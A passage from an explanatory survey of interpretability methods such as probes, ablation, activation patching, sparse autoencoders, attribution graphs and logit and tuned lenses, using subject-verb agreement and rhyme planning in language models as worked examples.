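A model that reliably writes "is" after "The key to the cabinets" can't be matching the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinets". Like any cue conflict test, though, this one doesn't show what happens inside the model, which the methods below examine.

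### Probes and control tasks

To build a probe for number, researchers collect activations from many sentences, label each one "singular" or "plural", and train a classifier to predict the labels. The simplest kind is linear:

P(singular) = σ(θ · r + b)

Here r is the activation, θ is a direction learned in training, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability. The researchers then test the probe on new sentences.

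Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) did this with BERT in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*. They hid the verb and had the model fill it in. Using probes, they could decode a noun's number almost perfectly at every layer. At the hidden verb's position, they found no information about number at the input and nearly all of it by the middle layers.

If a model used the subject's number to choose the verb, we would expect a probe to find that number in the activations where the model makes the choice. But the probe might also find it there if the model matched the verb to the nearest noun, because activations carry a lot of information that doesn't affect the next word. The probe itself may also learn to read the nearest noun's number if the nouns in its training sentences usually have the same number. Testing the probe on sentences like "The key to the cabinets", where the nouns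 differ in number, would reveal this.

A probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept in every sentence, and trained a second probe to predict those labels. As the labels have no linguistic meaning, the probe has to learn them word by word. In our example, "key" might get the label "plural" and "cabinets" the label "singular". They define selectivity as a difference:

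selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random labels

They tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real task | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same network with 10 hidden units instead of 1,000 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the larger network could have got most of its score by memorising words. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

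*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. The paper's own method scored 74% on them, which would make it the least selective, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. Random labels for words are easier to learn when an activation makes it easy to tell which word it belongs to, so a high score on them isn't always due to the probe.

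Researchers still use control tasks, but adapt them to the shortcuts a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning would lead to success. Copying early activations succeeded more often than copying late ones, so a probe could do well from position alone. The researchers therefore also trained probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than these controls.

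*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as evidence that the activations encode the property. The model may still not use that property. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained a two-layer model on artificial agreement sentences and found that probes could read properties of the sentence structure that the model did not need. The model usually did need a single attention link from the subject to the verb. Blocking this link lowered accuracy by about 0.5 in three training runs, though in another run some of the information took a different route.

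### Removing a feature

Ablation tests whether the model needs a feature by removing it. In amnesic probing, introduced by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, researchers use the probe's direction θ to clean the activation:

cleaned r = r − (θ · r ÷ ‖θ‖²) θ

Subtracting the part of r that lies along θ leaves a vector in which the probe can no longer detect the property. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so researchers repeat the procedure until no linear probe does better than always choosing the most common label. They then run the rest of the model on the cleaned activations.

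Removing so many directions can damage a model whatever they represent. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. The table shows some of their results for BERT's final layer, whose activations have 768 dimensions. The input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT was right about 94% of the time before any directions were removed.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
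|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name, if any | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The evidence is good for parts of speech, where removing random directions did little harm. It is much weaker for grammatical roles, because removing almost any 738 of 768 directions would ruin the model. BERT doesn't seem to use information about where a phrase starts at this layer, though a probe can read it fairly well. It may have used that information in earlier layers. But when the researchers hid the word, removing information about phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point.

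Elazar and colleagues also report that a property's probe accuracy did not correlate with its importance for word prediction. They tested only six properties, too few to rule out a correlation, but the phrase-boundary result is enough to show that a model can carry information it doesn't use.

After "The key to the cabinets," a model could match the verb to the subject or to the nearest noun. If it follows the subject, erasing the number information at "key" should make its prediction of a singular or plural verb less certain. If it follows the nearest noun, erasing that information at "key" should have no effect, but erasing it at "cabinets" should. When the subject is also the nearest noun, both rules predict the same result.

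Lasri and colleagues found that erasing grammatical number at the subject impaired BERT's subject-verb agreement up to layer 8, while erasing it at the masked verb did so only after layer 9, so the information seems to have reached the verb by then. Removing from nouns the directions that encode number in verbs did not impair agreement, which suggests that BERT represents number separately in nouns and verbs. A probe trained on the wrong kind of word could therefore detect number but miss the representation the model uses.

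Erasing grammatical number at best reduces the model to chance between "is" and "are", which could also happen if the edit damaged the model. Reversing the feature is a stronger test because it should produce a specific wrong answer. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) multiplied the part of the activation that encodes number by 1 − α. Setting α to 1 erases number, and setting it to 2 turns singular into an equally strong plural. Their largest effects came with α at 5, which makes the reversed signal four times as strong as the original.

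With this setting, they reversed grammatical number at every position in layer 8. BERT had gotten 91.7% of verbs right, but after the change it got 84.6% wrong. If the change had only damaged the model, about half the verbs would have been wrong, so BERT was following the inserted number. To check for general damage, they applied the same change to words other than nouns and verbs. This did not make BERT worse at predicting those words, while changing eight random directions multiplied its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 53.

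Sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire is happy" give the most useful result for choosing between the two rules, because "teachers" is closer to the verb but only "author" shows the subject's number. When Hao and Linzen reversed number at the subject alone, in BERT's early layers, almost every verb came out wrong, so BERT must have been taking the number from the subject.

In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the same change had no effect, because "admires" also shows that the author is singular. A model can use a feature and still do well when one copy of it is removed. Other parts of a model can also compensate when researchers switch off the part that normally does the work. Hao and Linzen therefore say that their method can show that BERT uses a feature but cannot prove that it doesn't.

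A model may also use a feature but represent it wrongly. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a test for this, in which researchers shift the activation towards the correct grammatical number and see whether the model makes fewer mistakes. In one such experiment, agreement improved, as we would expect if some of the errors came from the model representing the wrong number.

### Copying an activation from another sentence

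Activation patching replaces an activation with one that the model itself produced for another input. Researchers run the model on "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", then run it on the first sentence again with one activation copied from the second. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measure the effect as follows:

effect = m(first sentence, with the copied activation) − m(first sentence)

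where m = log P(are) − log P(is). A positive effect means that the copied activation moved the model towards "are".

Copying the activation at "keys" should have a large effect if the model uses the subject's number, and none if it follows the nearest noun, because both sentences contain "cabinet". The results should be reversed for a second pair, "The key to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinets", because only the nearest noun differs.

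The two sentences should differ only in the feature under test. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) swaps subject pronouns to look for the attention heads responsible for subject-verb agreement in several languages. The method also works when both pronouns take the same verb form, because the swap can still change that form's score. In that case, an effect shows that the head carries some information about the subject, but not necessarily its number.

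In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) combined ablation and patching to study how Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, handles subject-verb agreement. They started with the model's average preference for the right verb, a log-probability difference of 3.48. If these are natural logarithms, the model gave the right verb about 32 times the probability of the wrong one. When the subject's grammatical number was changed, the preference was −3.48.

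They then looked for a circuit, a small set of components that does most of the work, and settled on 18 neurons and one attention head. They tested it in two ways. Setting the circuit's activations to their average values lowered the preference to 0.76:

necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) ÷ 3.48 = 78%

Copying the circuit's activations from the sentence with the other subject moved the preference to −2.29, so the model now favoured the wrong verb by about ten to one:

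sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) ÷ (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

On this measure, 100% would mean that copying the circuit has the same effect as changing the subject. Ten of the neurons are at the subject and respond strongly to plural nouns. The attention head carries the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb, and the other eight neurons affect the choice between verb forms. The results were similar for sentences with relative clauses and for 80 examples from Wikipedia, but the circuit failed when the researchers added an adverb. They chose some of the neurons by hand and don't claim that the circuit is the whole mechanism.

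Yao and colleagues counted a pair of sentences as correct only if the model chose the right verb in both. A model that followed the nearest noun would choose the same verb twice and fail every pair. Pythia-1b passed 94.8% of them, and the pairs it failed had a second noun whose number differed from the subject's. So the model uses the subject's number, but the nearest noun sometimes seems to outweigh it.

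Circuits are also less fixed than their diagrams suggest. By 2% of the way through its training, Pythia-1b had learned agreement, and two attention heads carried most of the information. A different head later took over, with little change in the model's accuracy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found 75 agreement circuits in five models by varying the words in the sentences. On average, the circuits in each model kept around 90% or more of its accuracy, and removing them left less than 1%. Circuits in the same model had different components but largely worked on each other's sentences. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that the components in a circuit are the model's only way of doing the task.

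### Switching features off and turning them up

Probing and patching require researchers to decide in advance which property to look for. A sparse autoencoder finds candidate features without labels. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each v is a fixed direction, each f is the strength of that feature in the current activation, and b is a constant. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce the activation, with a penalty for using many features at once, so most of the strengths are zero. Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M's activations, with 64 features for each activation dimension. Researchers then look at the texts in which a feature is strong and give it a label such as "plural noun".

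The label is a hypothesis about what the feature does. To test it, researchers can switch the feature off by setting f to zero or its average, or turn it up by adding more of v. If the model uses the subject's number, switching off the plural feature at "keys" should make "are" less likely, and turning it up at "key" should make "are" more likely. If the model follows the nearest noun instead, only changes at "cabinet" should have these effects. Turning a feature up too far can push the activation well outside its usual range, so a fair test also includes adding a random direction of the same size for comparison.

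Marks and colleagues measured how much of the model's agreement behaviour depended on a chosen set of features:

share = (score with only these features − score with none) ÷ (score of the full model − score with none)

In this calculation, the researchers kept a chosen group of components and set the rest to their average values. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Removing just a few of the features destroyed the model's ability to do the task. In more recent work that Yao and colleagues cite, researchers found circuits of neurons as small as those built from autoencoder features, so the advantage of features may depend on how researchers search for the neurons.

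For sentences with a relative clause, Marks and colleagues labelled a smaller circuit by hand. Some features detected the number of the subject and promoted matching verbs. Others detected the boundaries of the clause and helped to carry the subject's number past it. This is a clear example of a model using grammatical structure, but the labelled circuit accounted for only about a fifth (0.21) of the behaviour. The error terms, which held between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, are also unexplained, and removing all of them severely disrupted the model.

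Switching features off can also stop a model from guessing. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced data, its answers matched profession only 62% of the time and gender 87% of the time. A person then looked through the features the classifier used and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to the task. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54%, close to chance. This change shows that the features' labels were good enough to predict what the features did, not merely plausible.

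### Attribution graphs

A model can have too many features to test individually. Attribution estimates their effects from the model's gradients, which show how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly:

estimated effect = gradient × (activation in the second sentence − activation in the first)

If a feature's gradient is 0.5 and its activation differs by 2, the estimated effect is 1. Researchers can calculate this estimate for every feature at once, but it is exact only if the output changes linearly with the activation. Marks and colleagues found that it underestimated effects in the earliest layers, and used a more accurate version that adds up gradients at ten points between the two activations.

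An attribution graph extends this idea to the links between features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes the usual method, in which researchers build a simplified copy of the model for a single prompt. The copy represents activations as sparse features and keeps the attention weights fixed at their values for that prompt. Researchers can then calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the scores of possible next tokens.

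If a model uses the subject's number, its graph for "The key to the cabinets" should have a strong path from a singular feature at "key" to "is". If it follows the nearest noun, the main path should run from a plural feature at "cabinets" to "are". But the two rules differ mainly in which noun the model attends to, and the graph can't explain why the model attended to "key" rather than "cabinets" because the attention weights are fixed.

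An attribution graph describes the simplified copy of the model, and the original may work differently. Yao and colleagues used a related attribution method to rank neurons, but they treated the ranking as a source of hypotheses, which they tested by ablation and patching. An attribution graph gives much more detail than a single patch, but it needs the same kind of confirmation.

### Patches that open a dormant pathway

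Patching can produce the expected answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three hidden units. To apply it to agreement, let the input x be 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one. The network computes:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit

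The output equals x, which reaches it only through the third unit. The first unit also contains x, but no later computation uses that unit. The second unit would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero.

For a singular subject, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1). Now suppose that a researcher patches in the value from a plural subject, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The formula for patching along a direction v of length 1 is:

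patched activation = original + (p′ − p) v

where p and p′ are the positions of the original and the other activation along v. The result is (0, −1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, or plural. The patch works perfectly, although the third unit still has the value for a singular subject. The difference in the first unit has switched on the second, which the network never uses on real inputs.

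Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then gives something to the other person, so the right name is "Mary". They searched one layer's small network for a direction that would make the model favour "John", and patching along the best one removed 47% of its preference for "Mary". But patching the network's whole activation slightly strengthened that preference. At least three-quarters of the dimensions in that activation have no influence on later layers. When the researchers removed the part of their direction in those dimensions, the effect fell from 47% to 13.5%. A direction in the main stream of activations between layers passed the same test, with its effect falling only from 141% to 128%.

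Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion is too broad and would also reject good explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues admit that the distinction between real and illusory directions is artificial in their three-unit network, where a different choice of axes would swap the two. They think this argument is less convincing for GPT-2, because the new axes would have to mix separate parts of the model.

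The checks are useful whoever is right about the definition. Yao and colleagues used a similar search to find a direction inside their attention head that accounted for about 71% of agreement on both of their measures. Patching the whole head gave nearly the same result, and patching everything in it except that direction did almost nothing. Their result differs from the one in GPT-2, where the direction had an effect but the component that contained it did not.

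### Interpretable features in untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders can find features with sensible labels even in an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random parameters. They had a language model describe each feature from examples, then tested whether the description was enough to identify which marked words activated the feature. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models.

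The labels in the random networks may have been correct, because even a random network turns each token into a consistent vector, so an autoencoder can recover a feature that responds almost only to the word "keys". In a further control, the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, and the scores fell to about chance.

The random networks lacked the more abstract features found in trained models. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but in random networks they stayed tied to one or a few. A feature for "keys" is therefore weak evidence that a model represents plural nouns. A feature that responds to plural nouns in general would be better evidence, if switching it off also changes the verb the model produces. An untrained network can't pass that last test because it hasn't learned any grammar. Heap and colleagues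 recommend routinely comparing autoencoders with random baselines.

A label can accurately describe when a feature is active without showing whether the model uses it, which is a new form of Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction. Tools that describe whole activations in words have the same problem.

| Method | Question it answers for number agreement | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Can a classifier read the subject's number from the activations? | Random labels, and sentences whose nouns differ in number |
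| Ablation | Does the model choose worse verbs without that information? | Removing as many random directions |
| Activation patching | Does the verb follow a number copied from another sentence? | Sentences that differ only in number, and patching the whole component |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which features represent number, and do they change the verb? | An untrained network, and switching features off |
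| Attribution graph | Which features probably led to this particular verb? | Ablation or patching in the original model |

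## Does a model guess first and take in the context later?

A model's layers work in sequence, so its prediction halfway through may be quite different from its final one. One account, much like Goodman's theory, is that the early layers guess a common word and the later layers correct the guess as they take in more of the context. The evidence comes from tools called lenses, which turn an intermediate layer's activation into a prediction of the next word.

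### How a lens works

To score the possible next tokens, a model rescales the last layer's activation to a standard size and multiplies it by a matrix W. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

final prediction = softmax(W · norm(h + all later updates))

Here h is the activation after some earlier layer, and the updates are what the later layers add to it. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, leaves out the later updates:

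logit lens = softmax(W · norm(h))

The logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at a given layer. This works well only if that layer represents the next word in the same way as the final layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that earlier layers often don't. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the token the model had just received.

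They proposed the tuned lens, which adjusts the activation first:

tuned lens = softmax(W · norm(A h + b))

Researchers train a separate matrix A and vector b for each layer to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. To check whether the lens relies on the same information as the model, Belrose and colleagues removed directions one at a time from the 18th layer of Pythia-410M. The directions that mattered most to the lens also tended to matter most to the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

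### Common words in the early layers

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, gave four models Wikipedia passages that stopped at random points, and applied the tuned lens at every layer. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses were among the ten most common tokens, such as "the". In the final layer, the share was about 33%. About 80% of the common tokens that were the top guess after the first layer were no longer the top guess by the last. The researchers call this pattern "guess-then-refine".

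These are guesses about the next word, whereas Goodman's reader guesses the word on the page. When a model processes "pony" in "The girl saddled her pony", a lens might show "the", which would be a guess at the word after "pony". So even if the account is right, it describes how a model arrives at a prediction and does not explain how it takes in the text.

### Does the guess come from the model or the lens?

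If an activation contained nothing useful about the next word, the tuned lens could do no better than set A to zero and produce the same probabilities from b every time. The constant probabilities that best match the model's final predictions are the average of those predictions, in which each token has roughly its usual frequency. The top token would always be the same very common one. A tuned lens will therefore produce common words wherever it can extract little information from the activation, whether or not the model represents those words.

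Gupta and colleagues considered whether the lens was biased towards common words. They found that the average probability it gave each token in the early layers matched the final layer's, but a lens that defaulted to average token frequencies would produce the same match. They also argued that a biased lens would favour common words in every layer, because the training method is the same throughout. That rules out a constant bias, but a lens that defaulted to average frequencies would also do so mainly in the early layers, where it has the least information to use.

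The researchers' best check was to retrain the lens with the influence of "the" on training reduced by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top guess in the early layers. This is evidence against a simple training bias, though they tried it with only one word. If W represents common words in similar ways, a lens that learned to favour other common words might also favour "the".

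With the logit lens, most of the top guesses in early layers were outside the thousand most common tokens. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's known failure to decode early layers. They are probably right, but this means the evidence for early guesses of common words depends on the tuned lens.

On either interpretation, the early activations contain little information about the next word. It is unclear whether the later layers start from a guess of "the" and revise it, or whether only the lens produces that guess. The correlation of 0.89 doesn't settle this, because it comes from a much later layer. Researchers could test it by removing whatever makes the lens favour "the" in the first layer and seeing whether the final prediction changes.

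The same problem affects the finding that function words settle earlier than content words. Gupta and colleagues took the word the model finally predicted and found the layer at which it first became the lens's top guess. This happened on average around layer 5 of Pythia-6.9B for determiners such as "the", and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. But a lens that defaults to "the" in early layers will match the final prediction early whenever that prediction is "the", even if the model has not yet settled on that word.

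Answers that take several tokens provide better evidence that easier predictions need fewer layers. In "New York City", for example, "City" is much easier to predict once "New York" is in the text. When Pythia-6.9B correctly recalled facts with three-token answers, the first token became a leading candidate around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. A tendency to fall back on common words can't easily explain this order.

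A model may keep processing even easy tokens through its middle layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each layer of Pythia-410M rotated the activations. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers all made similar small changes. The remaining 0.4% stopped changing early, and those the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents. Liu and colleagues argue that most middle layers do similar work and reduce errors by averaging. Their results are compatible with those of Gupta and colleagues, because a top guess can stay the same while the activation behind it changes. But they count against a sharp division in which some layers guess and others take in the context.

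### When the context takes effect

Activation patching gives evidence that does not depend on a lens. Gupta and colleagues used two tasks. In MMLU, the model answers exam questions by choosing A, B, C or D, and in SST, it labels a film review "positive" or "negative". They copied the activation at a given layer just before the model answered an SST question into the same layer just before it answered an MMLU question.

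Pythia-6.9B still answered the exam question with a letter from A to D when researchers copied the activation from an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it from a later one. The early activation had little influence on the kind of answer because the remaining layers could still draw on the exam question through attention. By the later layers, the activation already encoded the kind of answer required, and the remaining layers used that information.

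The researchers describe two phases, in which the model first collects the valid options and then reasons about which to choose. The experiment supports the first phase better than the second, because it counted only whether the answer was a letter or a sentiment label. The model may already have chosen between "positive" and "negative" by the time its activation contained both options. In three of the four models, the answers switched close to the layer the tuned lens predicted. In Llama 3-8B they did not, partly because the lens kept ranking "neutral", which was not an option, among the top candidates.

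The model starts taking in context before the switch. Kaplan and colleagues found that attention combines the pieces of a split word in the first two or three layers. A model therefore takes in some of the context almost at once and uses it to choose an answer later.

### Traces of later words

The predictions discussed so far concern the next token, but activations also contain information about later tokens. In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal and colleagues decoded tokens two to three steps ahead from a single activation, according to *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026). This does not show that the model was preparing for those tokens. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, even though the model needs no plan to produce them.

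Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for why a model's computation at one token can help it predict later ones. In pre-caching, the model computes something useless for predicting the next token because it may help with later ones. In the "breadcrumbs" explanation, the information that helps predict the next token also happens to help with later ones.

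To separate these possibilities, they changed how models are trained. Ordinary training adjusts the processing at each position to reduce errors there and at all later positions. Their "myopic training" adjusts it to reduce errors only at that position, so preparing for later ones isn't rewarded. If a myopic model performs as well as an ordinary one, pre-caching can't be contributing much.

They first built an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a signal for which of two outputs to produce:

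usual output = xₙ

occasional output = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

Computing sin(10xₙ) at position n does not help at that position, but it saves a lot of work if one of the next ten positions requires the sum. When only 1% of positions did, the ordinary model's scaled error was 0.096 and the myopic model's was 1.10, compared with 1.26 for a model that always answered zero. Probes confirmed that the ordinary model computed the sines in advance, even though there was a 90% chance (0.99 to the tenth power) that none of the next ten positions would need a given sine.

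Myopic training did little harm to a model of GPT-2's size on ordinary text, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. It did more harm to Pythia-2.8B, so bigger models may do more pre-caching. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also favours breadcrumbs as the explanation for why future tokens can be decoded. In Google's Gemma 2, the features most involved in pre-caching contributed less to predictions of later tokens than the features that served the immediate prediction.

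### Planning a rhyme

The best-known evidence of deliberate preparation comes from poetry. In 2025 Anthropic described how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "a starving rabbit". Using attribution graphs, the researchers found that features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

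When they then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. One of these poems opened with moonlight, and its second line was originally about a peaceful night. After "rabbit" was injected, the second line described the moon lighting the path of "a lone white rabbit". The model had written a new line to fit the ending, which a probe alone could not have shown.

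Hanna and Ameisen defined planning by two conditions. In forward planning, a representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. Their simplest test used the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", after which a model that plans to write "accountant" should first write "an".

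Of the Qwen-3 models tested, the two smallest always wrote "a", the much more common article. The model with 14 billion parameters got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Switching off its features for the word it planned to write after the article made "an" less likely, and strengthening such features in cases that a model had got wrong made "an" more likely. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct. The "an" cases are a small cue conflict test because the more common article and the planned word point to different answers, and the larger model usually followed the planned word.

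The Qwen models planned much less in poetry. In the larger ones, injecting a new rhyme sound at the end of the first line changed the rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of around 60%. But the words leading up to the rhyme suited the new sound no better than the original words did. The models usually seem to write the second line with little planning for its ending, then attend back to the first line for the rhyme sound as they approach the end.

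*What's the plan?* (2026) reports more general evidence for short-range planning. In all 23 models tested, steering the model towards a particular noun also changed its earlier choice of "a" or "an". Steering shows that a model can adapt to a plan that researchers supply, but evidence that it makes such plans itself has to come from features it activates without help, as in Hanna and Ameisen's article test. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between activations from which a probe can decode the rhyme and activations that change the rhyme when researchers replace them.

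These plans are for words the model will write itself. A model that plans to write "rabbit" can make that prediction true by writing the word, but it doesn't control the next word when it reads someone else's text. Planning would be guessing in Goodman's sense only if the model kept its expectation after the text contradicted it.

### After an unexpected word

Asvin G. and Lindsey tested what happens when the text departs from a model's expectations. They gave Llama-3.1-70B a context, added one token from its list of likely continuations, and measured how uncertain the model was about the token after that. Their measure of uncertainty was entropy, the average surprisal of the possible next tokens weighted by their probabilities. They repeated this with tokens from different places in the list and found a roughly linear relationship:

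(H′ − H) ÷ H ≈ a × (S − H) ÷ H + β

H is the entropy before the added token, H′ is the entropy after it, and S is the token's surprisal. The constants a and β come from fitting the data. Because H is also the average surprisal under the model's predictions, S − H measures how much more surprising the token was than expected. After more surprising tokens, the model's predictions became less certain. The value of a was similar for the chat model answering questions, the same model reading web pages, and the version without chat training.

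An unlikely word might simply lead to text that is harder to predict. To test this, the researchers found activations that tracked the surprisal of the incoming token and shifted them towards their values for high or low surprisal, without changing the text. High-surprisal values raised the entropy and low-surprisal values lowered it. General damage to the model would be unlikely to make it more confident, so this is good evidence that the model uses a representation of surprise.

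A model that responds to "pony" as unexpected must have processed some information about the word itself, just as a person must have to slow down at an unexpected word. The result doesn't show how well the model then uses the word's meaning.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also made a model depart from its plan for a whole answer. When asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, the chat model tends to settle on a topic before it writes anything. The researchers began its answer with "Haggis is" and compared the result with the same opening after a request to describe haggis. The model was less certain of its later words when it had not been asked about haggis, and the same happened in all eight subjects they tried. The version without chat training showed the reverse, so the vaguer question alone doesn't explain the effect.

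The chat model could also report that someone else had started its answer. In five topics where it did this reliably, it gave a probability of between 0.56 and 0.99 that the opening was not its own. The researchers then replaced the information stored at the user's question with information from the matching specific request, such as the one about haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth, although the answer was unchanged. The model had evidently stored a plan for its answer and compared it with the actual words, rather than replacing them with the plan.

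These experiments used simple prompts, and the most detailed ones used a single model that is now well behind the best current models. They also don't rule out the failures on altered puzzles, where a model may detect a change and still give it too little weight.

### Comparison with human anticipation

People also anticipate words, sometimes well ahead, and read unexpected words more slowly. A language model can't slow down, because every token passes through the same number of layers. Researchers have therefore looked for an equivalent of reading time inside the model.

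*The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) uses both lenses to calculate a word's surprisal at each layer, and reports that the depth at which the model resolves the word predicts how long people take to read it. This depth describes a prediction the model makes before it receives the word. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) comes closer to measuring the model's reaction to the word itself. It measures how far each new word moves GPT-2's activations from the path they were following over the previous words. This distance predicts human processing effort beyond what surprisal explains.

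Earlier layers can also fit human reading better than the last one. According to *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025), the advantage is greatest for rare and long words, which the final layer tends to predict with too much confidence. This does not establish that people read using something like a model's intermediate predictions. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) found that models whose final predictions all correlate well with human responses arrive at those predictions in very different ways across their layers, and at most one of those ways could match the human process.

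## Do models use sentence structure and stored facts, or shortcuts?

A superficial cue led many models to a wrong answer on the altered puzzles. When the cue points to the right answer, a model that takes the shortcut gives the same answer as a model that uses the relevant feature. Researchers have studied this problem for sentence structure, where a model might rely on which words tend to occur together, and for facts, where a name or the wording of a question may suggest the answer.

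### Shuffled words

In 2021, several groups of researchers shuffled the words of sentences and found that BERT and similar models often gave the same answers on standard tests of language understanding. The models seemed to make little use of sentence structure, but a test can reveal the use of structure only if the answer depends on it. A film review that contains "dull" and "tedious" is probably negative whatever order its words are in, so a model can classify it correctly while ignoring the order.

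Verb agreement is a better test, and it suits models that write from left to right. "The key to the cabinets" and "The cabinets to the key" contain the same words but need different verbs, so a model that ignored order would have no basis for choosing between "is" and "are". Yao and colleagues found that Pythia-1b usually takes the verb's number from the subject.

### Garden path sentences

A garden path sentence first suggests one structure and then turns out to have another. Most people who read "After the politician signed the bill" assume the bill is what the politician signed. If the next word is "was", "the bill" must be the subject of a new clause, and the sentence doesn't say what the politician signed. People slow down when they reach a word like this.

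A model that expects a comma after "bill" may have represented "the bill" as the object of "signed", or it may have learned only that "signed" and "bill" often appear together and that a comma tends to follow. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) looked for the features behind this kind of prediction in two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

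They used 72 sentences of three types and wrote two unambiguous versions of each sentence by changing the verb. "Rejected" needs an object, so it allows only the first reading of "the bill", while "arrived" can't take one and allows only the second. They then compared the probability of a comma with that of "was".

Both continuations became more likely where the grammar allowed them and less likely where it didn't. But after "arrived", Pythia-70M gave the comma about the same probability as "was", although only "was" fits. The researchers point out that a writer would normally put a comma after "arrived", so the sentence is odd however it is read.

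In the second type of sentence, "The guitarist knew the song" can end there or continue with "was too long". Both models gave "was" a higher probability than a full stop. Hanna and Mueller dropped sentences of the third type, such as "The woman brought the mail", from the later experiments because Pythia-70M gave a low probability to both continuations they measured.

### Grammatical features and word detectors

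Hanna and Mueller found the features by using sparse autoencoders and estimating how much each feature changed the difference between the two probabilities. In Pythia-70M, 65 features passed their threshold for the "politician" sentences and 155 for the "guitarist" sentences. They labelled all of these by hand because language models proved poor at labelling grammatical features.

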